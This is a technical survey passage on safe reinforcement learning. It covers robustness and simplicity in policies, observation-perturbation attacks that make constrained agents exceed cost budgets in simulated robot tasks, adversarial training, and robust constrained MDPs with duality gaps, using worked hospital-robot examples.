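Robust behaviour might usually be simple, which is consistent with the argument from representation. A policy that has to withstand misreadings of 0.05 gains nothing by switching corridors every 0.05, so training for robustness should remove stripes. The striped rule switches corridors nine times, while a threshold rule switches once. If robust policies in general had shorter descriptions, a person could at least understand the policy once it was described, even if the network stored it in a form that was hard to interpret.

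*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) offers some support. It compares two image classifiers trained on the same pictures to resist attacks. One only separates dogs from everything else, while the other also has to tell cats from aeroplanes. Robustness fell as the task became more complex. The comparison looked only at the boundary around dogs, so the simpler classifier's advantage didn't come merely from having fewer boundaries to cross. But this result is about simpler tasks, so it doesn't show that the robust solution to a given task is the short one.

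*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) argues that robustness is a by-product of interpretability. People recognise things by features that make sense to them, and tiny changes to a picture don't fool them, so a model that relied on the same features should be hard to fool as well. This seems plausible for images, but it doesn't help the delivery robot, whose only input is a feature that everyone understands but whose value is 0.05 too low.

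Robustness can also conflict with simplicity. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks in which every simple classifier is provably fragile and a more complex one is robust. In one of them, the answer is +1 or −1, and each input in a long list equals the answer with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 100,000 inputs, the sum averages 2,000 in the right direction and random variation almost never reverses it, so a simple classifier can add up the inputs and be right nearly every time. But an attacker who can shift each input by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran shows that every classifier based on a weighted sum has this weakness. Rounding each input to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack, but it makes the classifier more complex by one step.

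Rounding adds little complexity to a classifier. In another of Nakkiran's tasks, one input reveals the answer, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the answer from the remaining inputs, which takes exponentially longer. Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to appear in nature, but a milder case is easy to imagine. If a light at the corridor entrance turned red whenever the corridor was crowded, the robot could follow a one-line rule, unless visitors could operate the light's switch. In that case it would have to count people in a camera image, which would take a rule too long to fit on a page.

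Making a policy robust sometimes shortens it and sometimes lengthens it. In the corridor problem it does neither, because the fragile rule and the robust rule differ only in one number.

### A study that could find co-occurrence

The three properties could still tend to occur together in the agents people actually train. Testing this would require measuring all three in many agents. A brief literature search found no study that did so, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

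Some existing work comes close. Kohler and colleagues scored about 40,000 policies on reward and readability, but not on cost or robustness. Many of these policies also imitate the same few experts, so they amount to far fewer independent cases. Hesse and colleagues left out explainability because it depends on the explanation method used with a classifier. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) extracts symbolic rules from policies and uses measurements of those rules to assess robustness. That may be a useful diagnostic, but a researcher couldn't then use the same measurements to show that explainability and robustness occur together.

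A sound study might look like this:

1. Train about 40 agents on one task, each from its own random seed, using a mixture of ordinary, constrained, robust and readable methods.
2. Run every agent on new episodes without disturbances, and record its average cost and how often it goes over budget.
3. Attack every agent with the same collection of attacks, and record its lowest reward and highest cost separately.
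4. Ask people to predict what each agent would do in altered situations, with and without an explanation, and record how much the explanation helps.
5. Calculate the correlation between each pair of properties, holding training length and skill fixed.

The number of agents comes from a standard formula. To detect a correlation of r, a study needs roughly

N = ((z_α + z_β) / C)² + 3, where C = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

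For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 then requires about 29 agents, which matches the sample size in a UC Davis Health worked example for medical researchers. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85.

According to NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, the number of agents needed also depends on how many other variables the researcher holds fixed. Each variable adds about one agent. Testing three pairs of properties also requires a stricter significance level, and together these adjustments raise the number from 29 to about 40. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) sets out to analyse the correlation between robustness and interpretability by comparing two image classifiers, which is too few to establish a correlation because any two points lie on a line.

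The agents also have to be independent. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated safety tasks, comes with 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which would supply much of the pool. Training two agents with each would give 32, but agents from the same algorithm probably resemble one another, so they would count for fewer than 32 independent agents. One agent per method is also too few to judge the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split them into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

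This variation is an even bigger obstacle to showing joint production. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured enough run-to-run variation that confirming a gain of 5 percentage points would take 16 runs with the method and 16 without it, and confirming a gain of 2 points would take about 99 of each. Noisy measurements also make co-occurrence harder to detect, because they make correlations look weaker than they are. If only 70% of the variation in each score reflects true differences between agents, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.35, and the basic requirement rises from 29 agents to about 62.

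Training length is the most important variable to control for, because it can make two properties correlate even when there is no direct link between them. If each property has a correlation of 0.7 with training length, they will have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library for constrained agents with saliency maps, reports that its explanations stabilize as the policy does, and that trends in the explanation measures follow constraint satisfaction. It calls this a "deep synergy between safety and interpretability", but almost anything that improves with training would show the same pattern.

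Skill is harder to control for, because a weak agent that never reaches the dangerous part of a task may look safe, steady and predictable. Comparing agents that earn the same reward can create a false trade-off between safety and robustness. If both reduce reward, then of two equally skilled agents with the same reward, the one that gave up more reward for safety must have given up less for robustness. A better measure of skill would be the reward that the same network earns when trained for the same amount with no constraint and no attacker.

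The measures of two properties shouldn't depend on the same quantity either. According to *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), the known connection between robustness and clear saliency maps may exist because both depend on the input gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each input. A study that scored explainability with gradient-based maps and robustness with gradient-based attacks might only be measuring the gradient twice. Asking people to make predictions, as in step 4, avoids this problem, but it is slow and expensive for 40 agents, which may be one reason nobody seems to have done it.

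Even a well-established correlation of 0.5 would be fairly weak evidence about any one agent, so the hospital would still have to count the bumps. If both properties follow a bell curve, an agent from the more robust half of the pool has a two-in-three chance of also being in the safer half, compared with one in two for an agent picked at random.

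## Whether agents that satisfy constraints still do so under perturbed observations

The delivery robot's 0.4 rule exceeds its cost budget as soon as its sensor reads slightly low. This invented example is enough to show that satisfying a constraint doesn't imply robustness, but it doesn't show how agents trained in practice behave. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied that question in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, when most research on disturbed observations measured only lost reward. They proved that the best policy satisfying the constraint usually uses its entire cost budget, then measured how much cost small observation errors caused in six simulated tasks.

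### Why the best permitted policy uses its whole budget

A tempting policy is one that earns more reward than the best permitted policy. Every tempting policy exceeds the cost limit κ, because no permitted policy earns more than the best one. Liu and colleagues prove that when tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly κ.

Suppose someone claims that the delivery robot's best permitted policy is to take the short corridor when crowding is below 0.2. This earns 6.8 and causes 0.02 bumps. "Always short" is tempting, since it earns 10 and causes 0.5 bumps. Now let the robot toss a weighted coin before each delivery and follow "always short" with probability

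α = (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.5 − 0.02) = 0.125.

The mixture causes 0.08 bumps on average, just within budget, and earns 0.125 × 10 + 0.875 × 6.8 = 7.2. This is more than 6.8, so the claim was wrong. The same argument rules out any candidate that doesn't use its whole budget.

The lemma applies only if a tempting policy exists. With a budget of 0.5 bumps, the robot could always take the short corridor and no policy would be tempting. Liu and colleagues suggest that a budget above the highest cost of any single step rules out temptation, but this can't be right in general, because costs add up over an episode. If each step can cost 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total can reach 100, so every policy is sure to meet the budget only if it is at least 100.

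The agent must also be able to toss the coin, or do something equivalent. A robot that has no crowding sensor and must use the same corridor every time has only two policies, which cause 0 and 0.5 bumps. The best permitted one is "always long", which uses none of the allowed bumps even though "always short" is tempting. Liu and colleagues expect most environments to offer enough policies to make the coin unnecessary. The argument also depends on the limit being an average. If the robot had to stay within a limit on every delivery, the mixture would break it whenever the coin picked the tempting policy.

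Even where the lemma holds, it doesn't prove that observation errors will do harm. If the robot's sensor is useless, its best permitted policy is to take the short corridor 16% of the time, whatever the sensor reads. This policy uses the whole cost budget, but misreadings can't raise its cost. A policy is fragile when it has no room for extra cost and relies on observations to avoid cost.

### Violations that look like good performance

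If an observation error raises the reward of the best permitted policy, the agent must be over budget. The error makes the agent act as if it were following a different policy, and any policy that earns more than the best permitted one (a "tempting" policy) exceeds the budget. For example, when the delivery robot's sensor reads 0.1 too low, the robot's reward rises from 7.6 to 8.0 and its bumps rise from 0.08 to 0.125.

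A hospital that tracks only delivery times would mistake this for an improvement. Liu and colleagues point out that operators can usually monitor speed or progress all the time, while a safety signal may show nothing until a collision. Operators also tend to set alarms for poor performance, not unusually good performance.

An alarm that responds to either a rise or a fall might help. In the example, the share of trips through the short corridor rises from 40% to 50%. The hospital would need about 150 deliveries to detect that rise with 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, compared with about 260 to detect the rise in bumps. By then the robot would have caused about 19 bumps, more than the 12 the budget allows after 150 deliveries.

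### Six simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues trained a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" on two kinds of task. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for covering distance between two boundaries and incurs a cost for each step on which it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for travelling round a circle and incurs a cost for each step outside the safe region, which excludes part of the circle. The agents learned with a version of PPO-Lagrangian that damps swings in the penalty λ. The cost limit was 5 per episode in every task.

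The errors could change each number in an observation by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Some errors were random, and others came from two disturbances aimed at the particular agent, one to raise its cost and the other to raise its reward. The table gives averages for unprotected agents over five training seeds, with 50 test episodes each.

| Task | Reward, no errors | Cost, no errors | Cost, random errors | Cost, cost-raising errors | Cost, reward-raising errors | Reward, reward-raising errors |
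|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184 | 184 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.00 | 20.5 | 79 | 79 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.30 | 2.2 | 66 | 121 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.32 | 29.6 | 39 | 89 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.55 | 14.3 | 24 | 20 | 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.47 | 4.9 | 67 | 81 | 232 |

Every agent stayed within its budget under nominal conditions but exceeded it under both targeted disturbances. Random errors were enough to cause this in four of the six tasks, so it can happen without an attacker.

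In Car-Run, cost rose from 0.16 to 184 while reward rose by 11%. Reward in that task mostly measures distance, so the car was probably driving about 11% faster than usual. Cost counts unsafe steps, and an episode lasts 200 steps, so the car probably broke a limit for most of the episode. But cost doesn't measure how serious the violations are, so a car that stays slightly above the speed limit throughout an episode has a higher cost than one that spends 50 steps far outside the boundaries.

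The errors designed to raise reward didn't always do so. In Drone-Circle, they cut it from 707 to 122, a drop any operator would notice. The errors designed to raise cost didn't always raise it the most either. In Car-Circle, they led to a cost of 39, while the reward-raising errors led to 89. Both kinds of error rely on learned estimates of future reward and cost, which can be wrong. The worst-case cost in each row is therefore at least the higher of the two cost figures.

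A developer who tested only with observation errors meant to lower reward, a test borrowed from research on reward, could have missed these violations. Liu and colleagues also tried such errors on four of the tasks. In Car-Run, the unprotected agent's reward fell from 561 to 497 and its cost fell to zero. In Ant-Circle, its reward fell from 187 to 68 and its cost fell to 1.2. A robot that slows down or turns away from the boundary loses reward but becomes safer.

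### A budget that was hardly spent

The lemma doesn't explain the Car-Run result very well. The best permitted policy would have had a cost of 5, the whole budget, but the trained agent's cost was 0.16, or about 3% of that. Discounting can't account for the gap, because it only makes the total smaller. Despite this margin, the agent's cost rose to 37 times the budget when its observations were perturbed.

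How far an agent's cost is below its limit also doesn't predict which agents are fragile. Random errors in the observations raised the Ant-Circle agent's cost only from 4.47, which was already close to its limit, to 4.86. They raised the Drone-Run agent's cost from 0 to 20.5.

A more likely explanation is that some agents operate very close to a physical limit. With a speed limit of 1.5, a car travelling at 1.49 incurs no cost, just like a car travelling at 1. The faster car's average cost can be near zero even though a small error in its observed speed would push it over the limit at almost every step. Reward rises with speed in the Run tasks, so training encourages the agent to drive as close to the limit as it can.

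Results from other training algorithms loosely fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues also tested FOCOPS, CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian, which use different methods to learn within a cost limit, and all of them exceeded the limit under targeted errors. In Car-Run, the two versions with the highest rewards without errors, 561 and 545, incurred costs of 184 and 168 under targeted errors. The others had rewards between 435 and 530 without errors and costs between 23 and 90 with them.

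*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In its longer Car-Run episodes, an ordinary agent earned a reward of 853, while cars trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly and earned between 721 and 794. The FOCOPS cars incurred no cost from targeted observation errors of up to 0.10. With errors of 0.20, they incurred costs between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary agent. The margin gained by driving more slowly doesn't guarantee safety, though. The FOCOPS cars that Liu and colleagues tested had a similar reward per step, but a disturbance with more information about the agent raised their cost to 27 with errors of only 0.05.

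If this explanation is right, lowering the budget is a poor way to protect an agent, because the Car-Run agent would already have satisfied a budget of 0.2. A designer could instead tighten the limit inside the cost function, for instance by assigning a cost to any speed above 1.3 when the real limit is 1.5. The agent would then have a margin below the real limit even if it drove at the tightened one. None of these experiments tried this, so it is unknown how much reward the agent would lose.

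The bonus for random actions in *Viability of Future Actions* also taught agents to keep their distance from constraint violations, but Liu and colleagues found no such benefit when observations were disturbed. When they raised the weight on randomness in SAC-Lagrangian from 0.0001 to 0.1, the cost under observation errors chosen to raise it increased from 42 to 168 in Car-Run and from 84 to 113 in Car-Circle, though not steadily. The two findings are compatible because random errors in an agent's actions partly cancel out over time, while targeted errors in its observations can push it the same way at every step.

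### Training for steady reward

Smoothness regularisation, which penalises a policy for responding differently to similar observations, is a standard way to make an agent reward-robust. Liu and colleagues added it to their budgeted agents and compared the result with a form of adversarial training that requires the agent to stay within its cost budget while its observations are disturbed. All the costs in this table were measured under cost-raising errors, and the last two columns give reward without errors.

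| Task | Cost, no protection | Cost, smoothed | Cost, adversarially trained | Reward, no protection | Reward, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184 | 14 | 0.0 | 561 | 506 |
| Drone-Run | 79 | 52 | 3.0 | 346 | 263 |
| Ant-Run | 66 | 71 | 2.2 | 703 | 615 |
| Car-Circle | 39 | 126 | 1.4 | 447 | 270 |
| Drone-Circle | 24 | 73 | 0.9 | 707 | 310 |
| Ant-Circle | 67 | 76 | 1.9 | 187 | 122 |

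Smoothing left the agent over budget in all six tasks. It helped a great deal in Car-Run, but the cost of 14 was still nearly three times the budget. In Car-Circle it raised the cost to 126, from 39 for the unprotected agent.

Robustness in reward can be a poor guide to cost, as the Car-Circle agent shows. Under reward-raising errors, the smoothed agent earned a reward of 469, compared with 436 without errors, but its cost was 94. Anyone who measured only reward would have called it robust to those errors.

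Part of the unprotected agents' apparent advantage in the Circle tasks may come from failing at the task altogether. In Drone-Circle, the cost-raising errors cut the unprotected agent's reward from 707 to 153, while the smoothed agent still earned 339. A drone that cannot follow the circle may spend less time in the unsafe part of it. In the same task, Fan and colleagues found that increasing the size of the errors raised the share of unsafe steps from 9% to 26%, but it also raised the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%, and beyond a certain error size the total cost per episode fell. Testers should therefore report the rate of unsafe steps and the number of early endings alongside total cost.

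### Adversarial training and its price

This kind of adversarial training targets constraint-robustness directly, because the penalty λ rises until the cost under disturbance is within budget. Liu and colleagues gradually increased the size of the errors, because large errors at the start can stop an agent from exploring.

In Car-Circle, this reduced the cost under cost-raising errors to 1.4, but the agent's reward without errors fell from 447 to 270. Across the six tasks, the loss of reward ranged from 10% in Car-Run to 56% in Drone-Circle. By comparison, the delivery robot loses about 5% of its reward when it lowers its threshold to allow for errors of 0.1. A simple rule can give up only as much reward as safety requires, but a neural network trained against an approximate opponent probably gives up more.

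This loss of reward may depend on how much reward the agent received before. When Liu and colleagues trained FOCOPS against reward-raising errors in Car-Circle, its reward without errors barely changed, from 304 to 306, and its cost under cost-raising errors fell from 31 to 1.6. But the ordinary agent received a much higher reward of 447, so FOCOPS may have been giving up reward even before this training.

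Adversarial training protects an agent against the whole set of errors only if the agent trained on the worst of them, and nobody knows whether it did. The agents trained on cost-raising errors stayed within their budget under those errors in all six tasks, but exceeded it under reward-raising errors in five. Training on reward-raising errors protected agents more evenly, though it still failed in some cases. In Drone-Circle, one such agent incurred a cost of 2.4 under the errors it had trained on and 12.3 under errors chosen only to change its actions as much as possible.

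The method is also slow to train, taking between four hours and seven days per agent. Liu and colleagues warn that it could be expensive on real robots, because it requires disturbing the robot's observations while it gathers data.

### A bound that allows more than the maximum

Since tests can miss the worst errors, a proof would be more reassuring. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the cost that any disturbance in the ε-ball can cause over an episode. If a policy is within budget without errors, its cost under disturbance is at most κ plus

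2LεC × (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) × (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

C is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state in one step. L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its observations. With L = 1, a change of 0.05 in the observation can change the action probabilities by at most 0.05 in total variation, a distance between distributions that ranges from 0 to 1.

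Take L = 1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99, C = 1 and p = 0.1:

1. 2LεC = 0.1
2. 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² = 100 + 1,980 = 2,080
3. p + γ/(1 − γ) = 0.1 + 99 = 99.1
4. The permitted excess is 0.1 × 2,080 × 99.1, or about 20,600.

An agent that incurred the highest possible cost at every step forever would have a total discounted cost of 100, so the bound gives no information here. The proof appears to allow a 2 in place of the 4, but the excess would still be about 10,800.

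For the bound on the excess to fall below the experiments' budget of 5, Lε would have to be below about 0.00023. With errors of 0.05, L would have to be less than 0.005, so only a policy that almost ignores its observations would get a useful guarantee. The smoothed delivery robot, whose chance of taking the short corridor falls gradually between readings of 0.2 and 0.6, has an L of 2.5, which is more than 500 times too large. The bound doesn't apply to the robot that switches at 0.4, because that robot has no finite L.

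Liu and colleagues take the term p as a sign that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The experiments suggest that this is good advice, but the bound gives it little support, since setting p to zero lowers the excess by only about 20 out of 20,600.

### Errors that build up over time

Some errors persist and grow, as when a low sun gradually dazzles a car's camera. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to withstand disturbances linked from one step to the next. They ran each method with ten seeds, using ball and car robots on the Run and Circle tasks.

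Their unprotected agents reproduced the earlier result for Car-Run, where cost rose from 0 to 282 under cost-raising errors and to 54.5 under random ones. But in Car-Circle, random errors left the cost at 0.2, compared with 29.6 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The new agents also earned much less reward, 175 compared with 447, so they may have been more cautious.

The next table compares agents trained on cost-raising errors with agents trained by the new method, TCRL.

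| Task | Trained on cost-raising errors: cost under those errors | The same agents: cost under time-linked errors | TCRL: cost under cost-raising errors | TCRL: cost under time-linked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Each method does best against the disturbance it was designed for. TCRL keeps cost within the earlier threshold of 5 per episode in every task under time-linked errors, but exceeds it in three of the four tasks under ordinary cost-raising errors. Anyone who expects both kinds of error in deployment would have to train the agent against both.

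These experiments also show that extra reward does not always mean a violation. In Car-Run, the TCRL agent earned 900 under time-linked errors, compared with 760 without errors, at a cost of only 0.2. If those figures are right, some policy can earn 900 at almost no cost, so none of the trained agents had found the best permitted policy. Extra reward guarantees a violation only when an agent has already found that policy. For other agents, an unexpected rise in reward is a reason to check the costs, but it may be harmless.

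### Controllers that keep their workings private

The targeted errors in the earlier experiments used the agent's own network and its estimates of future cost, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. Fan and colleagues asked whether an outsider could design disturbances that cause violations using only recordings of safe behaviour and practice in a similar environment. They tested one agent in each of five simulated tasks, over 50 episodes for each size of error. Liu and colleagues had released four of the agents, so those results aren't a fully independent check.

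| Task | Cost, no errors | Cost, smallest errors tried | Cost, largest errors tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 1.14 | 80.6 | 124.8 |
| Car-Run | 0.10 | 1.9 | 256.6 |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 8.7 | 256.1 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.16 | 27.2 | 54.8 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 |

On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, reward fell only from 257 without errors to 247 under the largest errors, so again anyone monitoring only task performance would have had almost no warning. The cost counted only speeding. Collisions and leaving the road ended the episode without adding to the cost.

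Privacy seems to give some protection against small errors. In Car-Run, errors of 0.05 raised the cost only to 1.9, while errors of the same size chosen with inside information had raised it to 184 in shorter episodes. In three of the 15 combinations of task and error size, the disturbance did no better than random errors. But keeping one controller's recordings secret wouldn't help much, because in a further test on the four robot tasks, recordings of a different controller doing the same task typically worked about as well.

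Fan and colleagues also tested agents that Liu and colleagues had trained to resist disturbances, and found nearly the opposite ranking of methods. These are average costs with errors of 0.10:

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, cost-raising errors | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Smoothed | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothed, using cost-raising errors | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

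The errors here were two to four times as large as those in the agents' training, which may be why adversarial training did so badly. Learning to cope with smaller errors does not necessarily prepare an agent for larger ones.

There are reasons for caution about the last method's success. In Car-Circle, Liu and colleagues had raised the cost of agents trained this way to 91 with observation errors of only 0.05. The figure of 0.8 comes from a single agent and a disturbance computed without access to the agent's internals. When Fan and colleagues computed the disturbance using the agent's own network, the cost rose to 7.5. In Drone-Run, the same method reduced the reward earned without observation errors from 1,137 to 553, so that agent may have stayed clear of the limit simply by flying slowly.

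Fan and colleagues also tested the disturbance on a small wheeled robot that uses a camera to drive around an indoor track. Its training allowed it to exceed a speed limit on 5% of steps, and it did so on 4.2%. It stayed on the track in all 20 test drives without observation errors and in all five with random errors. With targeted errors of the same maximum size, it left the track in 17 of 19 drives, typically after 93 of the 300 steps.

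This is stronger evidence about deployed machines than any of the simulations, but it covers one policy on one track. The errors also entered the software after it had processed the camera image, so the test shows what could happen if someone tampered with that software, but not that someone could cause the same failure by changing what the camera sees.

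## Requiring constraints to hold when the environment differs from the model

A robot with perfect sensors can still violate its constraints if the world responds to its actions differently from the simulator it trained in. For example, the floor may be wet, a motor may have worn out, or people may walk faster than they did in the simulator. A designer can prepare for this by replacing the single model of the environment with a set of models and requiring the policy to satisfy its constraints in all of them.

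### Separate worst cases for reward and cost

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, calls this collection the uncertainty set. It contains all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. A robust constrained Markov decision process uses the set twice:

maximise min V_r(π, P) over all policies π, subject to max V_c(π, P) ≤ κ,

where the minimum and the maximum each run over every model P in the set.

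Most methods assume a "rectangular" set, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) describes this as an environment that observes the agent's action before choosing what happens next. Rectangular sets simplify the calculations but can be too pessimistic. For example, a wet floor affects every route a robot could take across it, but a rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery only in the places where that harms the robot most.

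Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a two-state problem small enough to solve by hand. In a hospital version, a robot is either working or disinfecting itself at a dock. At each working step it either carries on or tries to dock. Docking succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%, and after one step at the dock the robot returns to work. It earns a reward of 1 for each working step, and each step at the dock counts 1 towards a cleaning requirement. (A minimum amount of cleaning is a cost limit with the sign reversed.) The discount factor is 0.5.

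If the robot moves to the dock with probability q at each working step, its discounted totals are

work = 4/(2 + q) and cleaning = 2q/(2 + q).

Suppose the hospital requires 0.1 of cleaning. A designer who trusts a simulator in which docking succeeds half the time would have the robot try to dock on 21% of working steps, which gives exactly 0.1 of cleaning and 1.9 of work. If docking succeeds only 25% of the time in the hospital, cleaning falls to 0.05, which violates the requirement, but work rises to 1.95, so the violation looks like good performance, as it did with the misread observations.

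| How often the robot tries to dock | Work, if docking succeeds 75% of the time | Cleaning, if docking succeeds 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 0 |
| 21% | 1.85 | 0.05 |
| 42% | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Always | 1.45 | 0.22 |

Each column uses the worst model for that quantity. Easy docking is worst for work, because the robot spends more time at the dock, and hard docking is worst for cleaning. The best robust policy is to try docking 42% of the time.

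### Why no weight finds that policy

The Lagrangian method would look for the policy the designer wants by maximising work + λ × (cleaning − 0.1), with each quantity taken in its own worst model. The robot that never docks scores highest when λ is below about 2.45, and the robot that always tries to dock scores highest when λ is above it. At 2.45 both score 1.755, while the policy the designer wants scores only 1.727. The method would therefore alternate between a robot that never cleans itself and one that guarantees 16% less work than it could.

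In an ordinary constrained problem, the right weight makes the wanted policy at least tie for first place, as a penalty of 8 did for the delivery robot without a crowding sensor. This property is called strong duality, and it means that the best permitted reward equals the lowest maximum of the Lagrangian that the designer can reach by adjusting λ. Here the two values differ, at 1.727 and 1.755. Ma and colleagues prove that robust constrained problems can have such a gap. Their numerical example sets the requirement at 1, which no policy in this problem can meet, so the figures here use 0.1.

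The gap comes from the difference between randomising once and randomising at every step. A robot could toss a coin once, before starting, to choose between two policies. In a single known model, some policy that randomises at every step spends the same average time in each state, so the coin adds nothing. With several models, there may be no such policy that matches the coin toss in all of them. Suppose the coin selects "always try" with probability 0.45 and "never" otherwise. To match the resulting work total when docking is easy, a robot that randomises at every step must try 37% of the time, but to match the cleaning total when docking is hard, it must try 42% of the time.

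The coin guarantees 0.1 of cleaning and 1.755 of work, so a designer who accepts such mixtures can close the duality gap. But a hospital might not accept a robot that never cleans itself on 55% of its runs. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof by Zhang and others that strong duality holds for a different class of policies.

### Working on whichever quantity is worse

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, avoid the weighted sum. They express the task itself as a cost J₀, which for the docking robot could be the working time it loses. Their method then repeats these steps:

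1. Calculate the policy's worst-case J₀ and its worst-case cost under each constraint, using a separate worst model for each.
2. Compare J₀/λ with the amount by which each cost exceeds its budget.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the largest of these numbers, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy.
4. At the end, keep the policy whose largest number was smallest.

When λ is large, J₀/λ is small, so the method reduces cost while the policy is clearly over budget and otherwise improves task performance. Since J₀/λ never reaches zero, a small violation can remain. With λ = 50, the docking robot's best policy by this measure is to try 40% of the time, which guarantees 0.095 of cleaning instead of the required 0.1. Aiming for 0.106 would correct this and still guarantee 1.726 of work.

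The full method includes a safety margin of this kind, called ξ. Ganguly and colleagues prove that it finds a policy within ε of the best reward, with no violation, after a number of iterations of order ε⁻². Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many iterations. An earlier method, EPIRC-PGS, needs about sixteen times as many and allows a violation of up to ε. The new proof rests on four assumptions:

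- **The best policy stays below its budget by a known margin ξ.** The docking robot's best policy has no margin, and an ordinary constrained problem with tempting policies generally has none either. Without this assumption, the guarantee weakens to order ε⁻⁴ iterations and a violation of up to ε. A designer could lower the budget by ε beforehand to compensate.
- **No model makes any outcome much likelier than the nominal model does.** The permitted ratio is β/γ, where β is below 1. With γ = 0.99, no outcome can be more than about 1% likelier, so if the simulator gives a 10% chance that someone steps out, the proof covers at most 10.1%.
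- **One policy is best from every starting state**, as judged by the method's own measure.
- **A separate routine can calculate each worst case accurately.** For sets without a structure such as rectangularity, this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The second assumption seems the most damaging, because it excludes most of the changes that would worry hospital staff. Ganguly and colleagues say this assumption is common in earlier work and did not enforce it in their experiments.

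The experiments also used a fixed λ of 50 and no known ξ, so the results are for a simpler procedure than the one in the main theorem. Across four small problems, this simpler procedure ran 1.9 to 6.0 times as fast as EPIRC-PGS. In one problem, a swimmer moves between six islands, and the water becomes more dangerous towards one end. The simpler procedure took 49 seconds on this problem, compared with 191 to 290 for EPIRC-PGS, and was the only one to find a policy within the limit.

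Ma and colleagues propose a similar method, RRPO. It improves whichever constraint the policy violates, and once the policy meets them all, it records the reward as a new minimum to beat. It also needs on the order of ε⁻² iterations, but both the lost reward and the constraint violation can still include an error that grows with the width of the uncertainty set. The guarantee is therefore weakest for wide sets, where a designer most needs it. The first version of the paper left out this error term, and Ma and colleagues added it after a discussion during peer review.

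### One adversary for the weighted sum

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the Lagrangian, the weighted sum of task cost and constraint costs, and uses a single adversary against it. The method alternates between updating the policy to reduce this sum, letting the adversary change the model within the uncertainty set to increase it, and adjusting the weights. Mirror descent, the update rule, keeps each new policy or model close to the previous one.

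After T iterations, the error is proportional to 1/T with exact values and to 1/T^(1/3) with values estimated from samples. Reducing the error tenfold with estimated values therefore takes about 1,000 times as many samples. The method of Ganguly and colleagues would take about 10,000 times as many, because reaching an error of ε takes ε⁻² iterations with about ε⁻² samples each.

This comparison favours mirror descent only if its objective leads to the right policy. In the docking problem, work and cleaning add up to 2 in every model. With a weight of 1, every policy, including the one that never docks, therefore scores 1.9 against a single adversary. Bossens and Nitanda infer a zero duality gap from Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfies the constraints by some margin. The docking problem meets this condition, because a robot that always tries to dock gets 0.22 of cleaning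 even in the worst model, but its duality gap is not zero.

The method might still work well in practice, because an algorithm can reach a good policy despite a gap. In experiments it achieved a higher penalised return than robust versions of PPO-Lagrangian and another method. Penalised return combines reward and violations in one number, so a high score alone doesn't show that a policy stayed within its budget.

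### Disturbances that respond or persist

A fixed set of models is better suited to describing a worn motor than other people, who may react to what the agent does. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it. The paper lets an adversary share control of the environment, so that the next state depends on both the agent's action and the adversary's.

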